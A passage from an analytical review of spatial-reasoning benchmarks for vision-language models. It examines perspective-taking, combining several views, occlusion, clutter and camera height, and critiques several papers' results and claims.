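Xiao and colleagues also used the perspective-taking questions of OmniSpatial, a broad test of spatial reasoning. They found a large gap between the camera's viewpoint and the others in every general-purpose model they tested. These are the percentages for some of them:

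| Model | Camera's view | View of a person or object | Imagined observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium effort | 81.4 | 55.9 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium effort | 83.3 | 49.7 | 45.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 84.3 | 48.1 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2 | 47.1 | 44.6 |

A gap of 25 points or more is far larger than any perspective gap in ReMindView-Bench, partly because these models start well above chance, so their scores can fall further. But the three columns contain different questions, so the objection about matching applies here too. The last column is also imprecise, because its percentages correspond to a set of 83 questions. The two GPT-5.6 models are only six answers apart on it.

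On CVT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, did about as well as careful people. Three annotators answered about 180 questions on each kind of scene and reached F1 scores of 84.9 percent on generated scenes and 81.8 percent on scanned ones. Given pictures of single scenes, the model scored 94.2 and 82.9 percent on the full sets. The comparison is not direct because the annotators saw only three scenes of each kind.

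Training on similar questions can also raise scores. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 43,000 examples made largely the same way as ViewSpatial-Bench, and its score on that benchmark rose from 35.9 to 82.1 percent. But the same model improved only from 46.0 to 46.9 percent on the relative-direction questions of VSI-Bench, so most of what it had learned evidently did not transfer to another test of direction.

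For the GPT-6 family, the evidence on perspective-taking is less direct. GPT-6 Astra Pro rarely noticed a rotated object in the odd-one-out test by Cao and colleagues, which suggests that it may still have trouble telling which way furniture faces. Other visual skills have improved abruptly. *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (Yan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced BrickVision, a test in which models must track things that are hard to identify in words and answer by pointing. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.7 percent, against 18.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.5 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

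BrickVision does not test perspective-taking, but its jump of 50 points between two generations suggests that old scores may no longer apply. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), which compares Astra with five other systems on 55 benchmarks, found that Astra was strong at 3D perception and further behind on tasks that need precise measurements. Most ReMindView-Bench questions require only choosing between broad directions or comparing distances. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 43.1 percent is therefore a poor guide to how Astra would do on them.

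## Combining several views into one layout

In four out of five ReMindView-Bench questions, no single picture shows all the objects involved. To answer these cross-frame questions, a model usually has to combine the pictures into one layout of the room.

Suppose the lamp appears only in a picture taken from the sofa's right-hand side, and the bookcase only in one taken from in front of the sofa. The question is in which direction the bookcase lies from the lamp, if "front" means the way the sofa faces. A model could work this out in four steps:

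1. Match the objects. Both pictures show the same sofa, once from its right-hand end and once from the front.
2. Work out how the cameras relate. The camera moved a quarter of the way around the sofa between the two pictures.
3. Place everything in one layout, with the sofa at (0, 0) and its front pointing north. The lamp stands between the sofa and the camera in one picture, so it is to the sofa's right, say at (1.5, 0). The bookcase is beyond the sofa in the other picture, so it is behind the sofa, say at (0, −2).
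4. Answer the question. From the lamp, the bookcase is 1.5 m to the west and 2 m to the south, a bearing of −143°, which is back-left.

An early error carries through to later steps. If the model mistakes the sofa's front for its back in the second picture, it will place the bookcase at (0, 2) and answer "front-left", even though it has recognised every object and judged every distance correctly. Identical objects cause similar problems. In a dining room with six matching chairs, a model that confuses one chair with another between pictures will also misplace the camera.

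### Are cross-frame questions harder?

In Xue and colleagues' results table, all 15 models score higher on cross-frame questions, which require several pictures, than on single-picture questions, with both camera patterns. With object-centric pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.8 percent on cross-frame questions and 41.2 percent on single-picture questions. Yet Xue and colleagues report that all the models they tested show "a clear performance drop" when a question requires several pictures, and they conclude that cross-frame reasoning is the key to better spatial reasoning across views.

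Most of that difference comes from guessing. Single-picture questions almost always have four options, while many cross-frame questions have two or three, so the chance level is 25.8 percent for single-picture questions and 32.2 percent for cross-frame ones. The table shows the results for people and some of the models after correcting for chance, in percent.

| Object-centric sets | Cross-frame | Single picture | Cross-frame, corrected | Single picture, corrected |
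|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.3 | 89.6 | 65 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8 | 41.2 | 20 | 21 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 37.0 | 28.5 | 7 | 4 |
| SpatialVLM | 34.7 | 25.2 | 4 | −1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.6 | 32.5 | 4 | 9 |
| SpatialMLLM | 33.6 | 32.2 | 2 | 9 |

Gemini did about equally well on both kinds of question, while some weaker models did better on one kind and some on the other. Only people showed the drop that Xue and colleagues describe, possibly because only people scored high enough on single pictures for their scores to fall much.

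Swapped column headings would not explain the contradiction, because a swap would also mean that people find cross-frame questions easier. The chance levels also fit the headings as they stand. Weighted by the number of questions of each kind, they average 31.0 percent, close to the reported overall 30.9 percent. If the headings were swapped, they would average 27.0 percent.

However, some of the cross-frame figures must be wrong. Every question is either cross-frame or not, so a model's average has to lie between its scores on the two groups. LLaVA-OneVision-7B averages 35.0 percent on object-centric sets but scores 34.6 and 32.5 percent on the two groups, and InternVL3.5-8B averages 26.0 percent but scores 25.3 and 18.8 percent. Both models' direction and distance scores fit their averages, so the error is probably in the cross-frame columns.

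Xue and colleagues do not appear to have corrected the table or the claim. The paper's listing has only the original December 2025 version, and the group's web page also describes cross-frame reasoning as the harder kind. Their argument also draws on an analysis of the models' written reasoning, which this problem does not affect, but the accuracy scores do not support the claim.

Even with correct figures, the comparison would be between different questions. A fairer test would keep the room, the question and the answer options the same and render two sets of pictures. In one set, a single picture would show both the lamp and the bookcase, and in the other, each would appear in a different picture. Any loss of accuracy would then come from having to combine the pictures.

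### Six views instead of one

Another approach keeps the type of question the same and gives the model more pictures. *MultiView-Bench* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) does this with simple Blender scenes instead of rooms. A typical scene has a cylinder in the centre, a cube near it, and three coloured rods that mark the x, y and z axes. For each axis, the model has to classify the cube's position relative to the cylinder as positive, negative or level. This gives 27 possible answers, so the chance level is 3.7 percent.

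The axes stay fixed when the camera moves, so the correct answer is the same from every viewpoint. The table shows how often some of the 15 models were right on all three axes.

| Model | One view | Six views |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.3% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5 | 12.7% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.8% | 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 5.3% |
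| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 2.0% |

Six views raised the scores of all eight newer models, by 25.5 points on average. The seven older models gained 12.2 points on average, mostly because of GPT-5 and o3. The three commercial models in the ReMindView-Bench study, at the bottom of the table, gained little or nothing. Their scores on that benchmark are therefore a poor guide to how well newer models combine views.

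The best score, 63.3 percent, is also better than it looks, because a single wrong axis makes the answer wrong. If errors on the three axes were independent, a model would need to be right about 86 percent of the time on each to reach that score.

A higher score with six pictures does not prove that a model has built a layout. A single picture leaves depth uncertain, since a near, low cube can appear in the same place as a far, high one. With six pictures, a model could pick the clearest one for each axis and ignore the rest.

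Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that isolates the effect of combining pictures. They took three pictures, straight from the front, the side and above, so that each showed only two axes. In one version, the model received all three pictures together. In the other, it judged each picture separately and a majority vote combined the answers. The older models averaged 37.0 percent with the pictures together and 46.3 percent with them apart, so having to combine the pictures lowered their scores. The newer models averaged about 78 percent with the pictures together, and separating them made almost no difference.

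The newer models still struggle to go from flat pictures to three dimensions. Their average falls to 47.1 percent on the full task, which shows the scene from an angle. Zhang and colleagues examined the reasoning and found that the models usually identify the objects and describe their positions within a picture correctly, but then misjudge which way an axis points.

Some models seem to answer as if the axes always point the way they do in textbooks. When Zhang and colleagues rotated the axes in the three-picture test by 135°, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 79 to 37 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 84 to 66 percent. At 180°, they scored 72 and 82 percent, so a half turn was again easier than a smaller one. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 23 percent to zero at both angles. Random guessing would have produced some correct answers, so Claude was probably answering for the usual arrangement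 regardless of the rods.

Placing the cube exactly on one of the axes should make the task simpler, and the older models did improve, from 18.6 to 31.3 percent. The newer models fell from 47.1 to 42.9 percent, which is harder to explain. In these scenes, the cube is level with the cylinder on two of the three axes. Perspective can make aligned objects look slightly out of line, so a model that confidently judges small offsets may answer "positive" or "negative" when the correct answer is "level".

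The choice of pictures also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' ViewNavigator system, a language model chooses where the camera should go next and a program keeps a running estimate for each axis. With no more than six pictures, the system raised GPT-5's score from 49 to 61 percent and Claude Sonnet 4's from 5 to 25 percent. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the system calls the models several times per question. With up to ten camera positions and several slightly shifted pictures from each, GPT-5 gained 27 points over its original score, but weaker models did worse than with six pictures.

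### Finding the picture that does not fit

A model that has combined several pictures into one layout should detect when another picture contradicts it. Same Space or Not, the odd-one-out test by Cao and colleagues, applies this idea to four pictures of a room, one of which shows it after a change. The model can identify the odd one out by checking which version of the room the other pictures support, whereas two pictures could only show that something had changed.

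Cao and colleagues made six kinds of change in rooms from seven sources. In a "mirror" change, they reflected the arrangement of the room, and in a "detail" change, they recoloured or replaced an object. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Change | Questions | People | GPT-6 Astra Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 101 | 97 | 92 | 58 |
| Detail | 101 | 97 | 83 | 56 |
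| Mirror | 101 | 95 | 64 | 25 |
| Object deleted | 101 | 98 | 61 | 43 |
| Object moved | 250 | 72 | 27 | 14 |
| Object rotated | 346 | 76 | 7 | 6 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 83.3 | 39.7 | 24.2 |

Astra Pro is almost as good as people at detecting a swap. A model can often do this by listing what stands where, for example a vase on the desk in three pictures and a clock there in the fourth. Moves and rotations are harder to detect because changing the camera position also shifts objects in the picture and shows them from another side. To detect whether a chair has turned, a model has to work out how the chair would look from the new camera position if it had not turned.

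The overall score depends heavily on how many questions of each kind the test has. Moves and rotations make up 60 percent of the questions. If all six kinds counted equally, Astra Pro would score 56 percent and people 89 percent. The gap would shrink from 44 points to 33, which is still large.

Cao and colleagues also checked the explanation behind every correct answer. About 30 percent of the six models' correct answers lacked an adequate justification, for example because the model described a change that had not happened. Astra Pro's score falls from 39.7 to 34.9 percent if only answers with a valid explanation count.

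### Pictures that only look wrong

The test is hard largely because of its distractors, which are unchanged pictures that seem to show a change. In one question, a basketball is missing from two of the four pictures. One of these shows the spot where the ball should be, so the ball has gone. The other doesn't show that spot, so it is consistent with the rest. A model that looks only for a missing ball can't tell which of the two has changed.

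The distractors also keep the task from being solved by simply comparing images. Cao and colleagues had 17 image-recognition programs pick the picture that looked least like the other three. The programs were right 17 to 22 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the picture that looks most different is often a wrong answer.

To measure how much the distractors matter, Cao and colleagues replaced each distractor in questions from a 100-question trial with a clear frontal view of the unchanged room. They kept the changed picture and the other two as they were. With these replacements, Astra Pro found every swap and deletion and nearly every changed detail, and four of the other five models scored at least 80 percent on all three types of change. Astra Pro's score on moved objects rose from below 30 to above 60 percent.

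Models can therefore recognise most changes when they have a clear picture to compare with. They have much more trouble telling whether a difference comes from the room or the camera. But the replacement both removed a misleading picture and added a helpful one. A third version with a neutral picture in that place would show how much each contributed. Cao and colleagues did not try the replacement on rotations or mirrored rooms, which include the lowest score in the table.

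The design process also affects how to read the low scores. Before building the full test, Cao and colleagues ran five models on the trial questions and used what they learned to design distractors meant to require combining evidence. Human reviewers also rejected questions they found ambiguous or lacking in evidence. The process therefore favoured questions that people can solve and models get wrong, so the gap between people and models is probably wider than it would be on an ordinary sample of questions about changed rooms.

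Cao and colleagues fixed the final 1,000 questions before testing any model on them and removed none afterwards, so they did not select individual questions based on model failures. The five models from the trial all scored below chance on the final test. Astra Pro, which they tested on the trial questions only later, was the only model to score above chance. They had not designed the distractors around its mistakes, which may partly explain its better result, but it is also the newest of the six models.

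Scores below chance also mean that a model's errors are systematic, which may make them easier to correct than a lack of ability. After training on 700 of the questions with explanations, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 58 percent of the rotation questions right in rooms it had not seen. It may have learned to compare headings between pictures, or only to recognise typical distractors.

### Supplying the missing steps

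If a model fails to build a layout, doing part of the work for it can show which part it struggled with. Cao and colleagues tried this with Astra Pro on 100 of their questions. It scored 40 percent with instructions on how to compare the pictures, and 61 percent when it also received each camera's exact position, heading and lens data.

Almost half of this gain came from moved objects, where correct answers rose from 4 to 14 out of 20. Rotations improved less, from 3 to 7 out of 18. Much of the difficulty with moved objects therefore comes from working out where the cameras stood, but telling which way an object faces remains hard even when the cameras are known.

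Cao and colleagues also compare these results with a baseline of 24 percent, but that comparison exaggerates the benefit. They selected the 100 questions so that exactly 24 of Astra Pro's original answers were correct, although the model had scored 39.7 percent on the full test. It might well have scored above 24 percent on a second attempt with the same instructions. The comparison between 40 and 61 percent doesn't have this problem, because both figures come from new runs.

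In another condition, GPT-6 Astra had to reconstruct the room in 3D from the pictures before answering. It scored 47 percent but found only 3 of the 20 moves and 3 of the 18 rotations. The accuracy of a reconstruction is limited by the accuracy of the camera positions, which the model had to estimate itself. That would explain why exact camera data helped so much more with moved objects.

### MindCube and the use of maps

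Researchers have also tried giving models a finished layout, mostly on a benchmark called *MindCube* (Wang et al., 2026). It tests whether models can work out what lies outside the current picture, such as what would be on your left after a turn. It has 21,154 questions about 3,268 images of real scenes, in settings called Rotation, Around and Among. In Rotation, the camera turns on the spot, as in a view-centric set. In Around, it circles the objects, as in an object-centric set. Most of the questions belong to Among, so the overall score mainly reflects that setting.

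People score about 95 percent on part of MindCube. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, says the best general models still score far below that. In the original tests, 17 models did only slightly better than guessing.

*Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* trained a model to draw a map of the scene before answering, which raised its score from 37.8 to 57.8 percent. Reinforcement learning raised it further to 61.3 percent. An earlier version of the paper also filled the gaps between the pictures with interpolated views, but this helped little.

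A map may not help a model that has not learned to use one. *Dense Reward for Multi-View 3D Reasoning with Global Maps and Local Views* (2026) includes a test of the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a reduced version of MindCube, without any further training:

| Map | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Room-centred map, drawn by the model | 41.3% |
| Room-centred map, supplied | 41.4% |
| Viewer-centred map, supplied | 45.5% |
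| Both maps supplied | 52.2% |

The model was equally accurate whether it was given a room-centred map or drew its own. If the supplied map was accurate, the model's main problem cannot have been a faulty layout. It still had to convert the map into directions from the viewer's position, the step that caused trouble in the perspective-taking tests. A viewer-centred map already gives those directions, and accuracy rose when the model received one. Even with both maps, it got almost half of the questions wrong.

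A conventional program can also do this last step. *Reasmory* (2026) presents a system that reconstructs the scene in 3D, stores the result and answers questions by running programs on it. The system's accuracy was similar in all three MindCube settings. It may be more useful to a robot than a model that reasons in words, but its score measures the reconstruction and the programs as well as the model.

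Training can also directly target the relation between the pictures. In *ViewFusion* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to align the pictures with each other before reasoning about the question. Its accuracy on MMSI-Bench, a test with several images per question, rose from 30.1 to 35.4 percent. A version of the original model made for longer reasoning did not achieve the same gain.

In most of these tests, researchers infer the model's layout from its answers to multiple-choice questions. *Theory of Space* (2026) instead includes prompts that require the model to write down the layout itself, as coordinates for every object, with the model starting at (0, 0) and facing north. Other prompts require it to list, in order, the objects it would see during a full turn on the spot. With both kinds of answer, a researcher can check whether a wrong reply follows from a wrong layout or contradicts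 a correct one.

### Matching views to a map

*REMAP* reverses the usual task by giving the model a map and asking it to find a place on it. Each question in the published dataset, *REMAP Full Benchmark*, has three first-person pictures and one view from above with numbered locations, and the model has to decide which number marks the target. The 3,888 questions use artificial triangular environments instead of furnished rooms, so a model cannot rely on knowing that sofas usually face televisions.

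The researchers varied the angles of the triangles and tested people and 17 models. The best models scored above chance but well below the average person. They had particular trouble when the task depended on a triangle's sides, even when its shape was very distinctive. In a furnished room, a model may be able to match a view to a map by recognising a sofa. The triangles contain no such objects, so the low scores suggest that models are weak at matching geometry.

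## Clutter, occlusion and camera height

A model can combine views only if it can find the objects in them. Clutter and camera height affect how much of the room the furniture hides from the camera.

### Hidden, out of frame or absent

A model may fail to find a floor lamp in a picture because an armchair covers part of the lamp, because the lamp is outside the frame, or because the room has no lamp. Benchmarks often call the first two cases "occlusion", and a model can confuse either with the third. Each of the three cases needs a different experiment.

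| Situation | What to change | What to keep fixed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden | Slide the armchair in front of the lamp | Camera and lamp | Usually stays the same |
| Out of frame | Turn the camera or crop the picture | The room | Stays the same if another picture shows the lamp |
| Absent | Delete the lamp and render again | Camera and all other objects | Changes if it depended on the lamp |

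In *SpatialMosaic*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) measure the first two separately in scanned scenes. To find the hidden share of an object, they render it alone and compute how much of it lies behind something nearer. An object's own back therefore doesn't count as hidden, though it may in ReMindView-Bench's visibility test. To find the share outside the frame, they render an image twice as wide and twice as high around the same centre and compute how much of the object falls beyond the original borders.

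The main test concerns objects that are out of frame. The picture named in the question shows only one of the two objects, and the model has to find the other in the remaining pictures. Accuracy rose in every task category when the named picture showed both objects.

Models make a different error when something is truly absent. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) uses pictures edited to remove an essential part, such as the needle of a pressure gauge. Models often reported the missing part as visible, although they were correct on 94 to 100 percent of the unedited originals. Qwen3-VL-8B was correct on only 29 percent of the edited pictures after reasoning. Models may make the same mistake in generated rooms, for example by reporting four chairs at a table that has three, because four is the usual number. ReMindView-Bench cannot detect this mistake because its software only generates questions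 about visible objects.

### Varying the hidden fraction

A few experiments directly vary how much of an object is visible. *TDBench* (2025), a test that uses overhead images, reduced the visible part from 100 to 30 percent while keeping the object's apparent size constant. The four models' accuracy stayed at about 90 percent or more until only 60 to 70 percent of the object was visible, then dropped quickly. The experiment treats an object partly hidden by a tree the same as one cut off by the edge of the image, so it cannot separate the effects of occlusion and cropping.

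*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) increases occlusion in finer steps. It tests a specialised model, not a VLM, that estimates which way an object faces. Answering questions from a sofa's perspective also requires this skill. A black rectangle covered a growing share of the bounding box around each object. The percentages show how often the estimate was within 30° of the true direction.

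| Share of the box covered | 0% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.8 | 74.8 | 70.8 | 44.0 | 20.4 |

Both curves are nearly flat at first and then steep. A comparison between "low" and "high" occlusion can therefore show almost no effect or a very large one, depending on where the two levels lie. ReMindView-Bench accepts objects with little more than 20 percent of their surface visible, so some of its objects may fall on the steep part of the curves.

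*CAPTURe* (2025) comes closest to a matched comparison. Models count objects arranged in a regular pattern, once with the whole pattern visible and once with an obstacle covering part of it, so they must infer the rest. The obstacle raised the average error by 6.3 percentage points in photographs and 4.9 points in synthetic pictures. People's error with the obstacle was only 3.8 and 0.9 percent, respectively.

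A large drop in accuracy can have causes other than occlusion. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested models on objects made of 10 to 15 coloured cubes, shown from two opposite sides. Qwen3.5-27B counted the cubes of every colour correctly for 3.0 percent of the objects, but for 52.4 percent when the same cubes appeared as separate flat tiles. Only one object in the test had a cube hidden in both views, so the images almost always contained the information needed. The tiles also removed the need to combine views and changed the layout, and the paper cautions that the comparison does not isolate occlusion.

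Lee and colleagues found that accuracy falls as a larger share of an object is hidden, but they sorted existing pictures instead of moving obstacles. The hidden share and the number of visible pixels are closely related in their data, so part of the decline may come from objects looking small. A scene generator could separate the two effects by sliding one piece of furniture in front of another. InfiniBench can produce videos with partly hidden objects on request, but Wang and colleagues report no model scores for them.

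### More objects in the room

Wang and colleagues did test how the number of objects affects five models. They used three tasks, all based on videos:

- Measurement: estimating a size or distance, such as the height of an object identified by its material and a neighbouring object.
- Counting: saying how many objects of one kind are in the video.
- Order of appearance: choosing the order in which three objects come into view.

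The counting task is called "perspective-taking", but it doesn't require the model to imagine the scene from another viewpoint. Its scores therefore don't measure how well the model handles the changes of viewpoint that ReMindView-Bench tests under the same name.

In the first experiment, rooms had between 5 and 50 objects, and performance declined markedly as the number grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Cambrian-S-7B, an open model for spatial tasks, held up better than the others. The second experiment varied the amount of irrelevant objects from low to high:

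| | Measurement, low | Measurement, high | Counting, low | Counting, high | Order, low | Order, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2 | 66.4 | 70.6 | 66.9 | 87.9 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5 | 45.8 | 41.3 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 47.8 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 47.2 | 45.0 | 56.0 | 54.2 | 50.2 | 29.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.4 | 47.8 | 53.0 | 52.1 | 79.8 | 47.0 |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 57.2 | 56.9 | 69.1 | 65.4 | 85.1 | 49.2 |

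Wang and colleagues describe the effect as slight, which fits the first two tasks, where the models lost two to three points on average. On order of appearance, however, the models lost an average of 28.5 points.

The scoring exaggerates this contrast. Order of appearance is multiple choice, so an answer gets full credit or none. The other tasks use mean relative accuracy, which gives partial credit for a number close to the right one by checking it against ten increasingly strict limits. A model that counts 8 chairs when there are 10 still gets 60 percent. Small additional errors therefore lower a counting score only a little, while an ordering answer with one misplaced object gets no credit.

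Wang and colleagues read the models' reasoning and concluded that the likely cause was confusion about which object the question meant. Clutter could also make the correct answer harder to determine, because a lamp may first appear as a sliver between two chairs, and the paper doesn't specify how much of it must be visible to count as having appeared.

The experiment may also have changed more than the irrelevant objects. The appendix defines the three levels by how much of the room is occupied: under 10 percent, 10 to 50 percent and over 50 percent. The example prompts specify a room's occupancy, which suggests that each level used new rooms instead of the same room with objects added. Larger furniture would then also raise the level.

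The 5-to-50 experiment has a related problem. Its example prompts ask for a living room with seats for a given number of people, or a bedroom with a given number of shelves. If the questions are about seats or shelves, the correct count grows along with the clutter. This may be why adding objects overall made counting much harder, while adding irrelevant ones made it barely any harder.

The type of extra object also matters. In *SpatialMosaic*, Lee and colleagues found that counting accuracy fell as a scene contained more objects of the same kind, and that models had trouble tracking a particular object across images. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that adding distracting objects lowered accuracy without making the models reason for longer, and that objects that conflicted in meaning with the target lowered it most. Adding a fifth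 chair is therefore unlikely to make a question exactly as hard as adding a vase would, even though each raises the object count by one.

Xue and colleagues found that accuracy on ReMindView-Bench also falls as the number of objects grows, which they attribute to ambiguity and occlusion in cluttered scenes. Guessing may contribute too. The software takes answer options from the visible objects, so questions usually have fewer than four options when few objects are visible. Even a model that ignored the pictures would therefore score lower in cluttered rooms, where it would have more options to guess from. Comparing only questions with four options would remove this effect.

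### Camera distance

Accuracy on ReMindView-Bench changes less with the distance between camera and target. It is slightly higher at near and far distances than in between. Xue and colleagues suggest this is because pictures taken up close overlap strongly, while those taken from far away show pronounced parallax, the shift of near objects against the background when a camera moves.

That explanation can only apply to object-centric sets. View-centric pictures don't overlap, and the camera turns on the spot, so there is no parallax between them. If most of the far pictures come from view-centric sets, as seems likely from the room sizes, the rise at the far end must have another cause. The mix of camera patterns wouldn't explain the rise either, because nearly all models score lower on view-centric sets. Plotting the two patterns separately would show whether each has a U-shape.

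### A higher camera

Wang and colleagues also rendered each scene from two camera heights, 1 m and 2.5 m. The scores at 1 m are identical to those for rooms with a medium number of irrelevant objects in the previous experiment, so the height comparison evidently covers only moderately cluttered rooms.

| | Measurement, 1 m | Measurement, 2.5 m | Counting, 1 m | Counting, 2.5 m | Order, 1 m | Order, 2.5 m |
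|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.9 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 77.4 | 70.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 | 41.2 | 42.0 | 55.5 | 69.1 | 31.3 | 49.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 45.2 | 45.0 | 56.1 | 68.3 | 36.2 | 47.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.2 | 47.6 | 52.9 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 57.0 | 57.5 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 72.4 | 78.8 |

The higher camera helped every model with counting and order of appearance but made almost no difference to measurement. Wang and colleagues think it gives a clearer and more complete view of the layout.

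Simple geometry supports them. If a camera at height H looks over a solid object of height h at distance d, the object hides a strip of floor behind it of length

L = dh / (H − h)

A chest 0.75 m tall and 2 m away hides the 6 m of floor behind it from a camera 1 m high, but only 0.86 m from a camera 2.5 m high. In most rooms, the chest would hide all the floor behind it from the lower camera. Measurement questions may benefit less from a higher camera because the camera path includes a clear view of each object that matters.

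The gain could therefore come from less occlusion, more objects in the frame, or an easier viewing angle. A researcher could separate these by raising the camera in a room where no object blocks another.

### Why higher can pass for farther

Camera height also affects a clue that a model can use instead of working out distance. In most pictures, things farther away appear higher up. For a level camera, a point at height h and distance Z appears

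y = f(H − h) / Z

below the middle of the picture, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500 and a camera at 1.6 m, a spot on the floor is 400 pixels below the middle at 2 m, 200 at 4 m and 100 at 8 m.

The clue is reliable for points on the floor but not for whole objects. A stool 3.5 m away can appear lower in the picture than a 2 m tall wardrobe 2 m away. The wardrobe's centre is 150 pixels below the middle of the picture, while the stool's centre, which is 25 cm above the floor, is 193 pixels below the middle.

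*Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) sorted the depth questions of two benchmarks by whether the farther object was higher in the picture. In EmbSpatial-Bench, it was higher in 80.9 percent of cases and lower in 10.7 percent, with the rest too close to call. In CV-Bench, a general vision test, it was higher in 363 questions and lower in 65. A program that always called the higher object the farther one would score 85 percent on these 428 questions without estimating depth.

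Every model Min and colleagues tested on the two benchmarks did better when the height clue was right. But photographs in which the clue is wrong may be difficult for other reasons, so they also built SpatialTunnel, a set of generated scenes that varies height independently of depth. Each scene is a square corridor, 2 m wide and 2 m high, containing two objects at fixed distances from the camera. The program moves each object through 16 positions around the walls, floor and ceiling, so either the nearer or the farther one can appear higher. There are 12 versions of each of the 256 combinations of positions, for a total of 3,072 pictures. The question has four wordings, two with the answer "yes" and two with "no", so a model can't gain by always giving the same reply.

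The table shows accuracy in percent. Random guessing would yield 25 percent on EmbSpatial-Bench and 50 percent in the tunnel.

| Model | EmbSpatial, clue right | EmbSpatial, clue wrong | Tunnel, clue right | Tunnel, clue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0 | 59.7 | 95.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 | 41.7 | 95.8 | 90.9 |
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 | 34.9 | 71.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 65.3 | 34.2 |
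| GPT-5.2, default | – | – | 67.3 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | – | – | 98.0 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 90.5 | 93.3 |

Molmo-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B fall below chance in the tunnel when the clue is wrong, so they are following it rather than guessing. Qwen3-VL-235B has a 32-point gap on EmbSpatial-Bench but only a 5-point gap in the tunnel. Much of its difficulty with the photographs may therefore come from something other than height, although two plain shapes in a corridor are also easier to judge than a real room. Gemini shows no sign of relying on the clue.

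Min and colleagues' results are mixed on whether the bias grows as models train on more spatial data, although they state that it does. They trained three small models on up to two million examples and tested each on both benchmarks. Compared with the original models, the versions with the most training had a wider gap in two of the six comparisons and a narrower one in four. The gap widened most for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on EmbSpatial-Bench, where training raised accuracy from 54.7 to 60.9 percent when the clue was right and lowered it from 32.6 to 24.0 percent when the clue was wrong.

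Image encoders divide a picture into small patches and label each with its row and column. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed the order of the row labels but left the picture unchanged. Depth answers that had agreed with the clue changed 25 to 36 percentage points more often than those that had not, so the models evidently get the clue from these labels.

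Apparent size can mislead models in a similar way, because near things usually look larger. In a second version of the tunnel, Min and colleagues enlarged the farther object and shrank the nearer one. The score of a Molmo-7B model trained on two million examples fell from 88.8 to 64.3 percent. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) made both clues conflict with true depth in rendered scenes and photographs. Models' judgements shifted towards the misleading clue in both types of image.

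Models don't appear to use these clues in every test. In *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026), VLMs averaged 52 percent on depth ordering with one clue and 53 percent with two, and none did significantly better than chance. Depth Anything V2, which is built to estimate depth, scored 65 and 74 percent on the same pictures. How much a model relies on height seems to depend on the kind of picture as well as the model.

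### Cameras that look down

ReMindView-Bench's cameras have a "lifted angle" of 25 to 35°. This setting can be read in two ways, and both make the height clue more reliable, although tilting a camera downwards doesn't by itself change which of two objects near the middle of the picture appears higher.

If the angle describes the camera's position above the target, the camera has to rise as it moves away. From 2.5 m up, with the camera level, the wardrobe in the example is 375 pixels below the middle of the picture and the stool is 321 pixels below it, so the stool, which is farther away, now appears higher. The clue would then work best at far distances, which might contribute to the rise at the far end of the U-shape.

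If the camera instead stays at eye height and tilts down by 30°, with a vertical field of view of 60°, the top edge of the picture would be level with the camera. Nothing above 1.6 m would be visible, so ceiling lamps and high shelves, which often break the rule, would not appear in the pictures.

The shortcut can help mainly with questions about which object is nearest to or farthest from the camera. These make up roughly 4,000 of the 50,000 questions, if the camera-and-object distance questions are split evenly among the templates. The shortcut does not help identify the object nearest to a lamp across the room. It is unlikely to explain Gemini's scores, given that model's results in the tunnel. It is a more plausible explanation for the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which Xue and colleagues also tested.

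They could check this without rendering new pictures. The metadata contains every object and camera position, so a program can compute which object appears higher in the picture and sort the distance questions by whether that clue gives the right answer.

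## Finding the step at which a model goes wrong

A model that puts the bookcase on the wrong side of the lamp may have misread a picture, misjudged where the cameras stood, or combined the two incorrectly. The answer alone does not show which error occurred. With scene metadata, a researcher can also check each statement leading to the answer, for example that picture 3 was taken from the opposite side of the sofa to picture 1. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* takes a similar approach with its coloured cubes, using one record of the correct answers for several tasks.

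### Scoring the written steps

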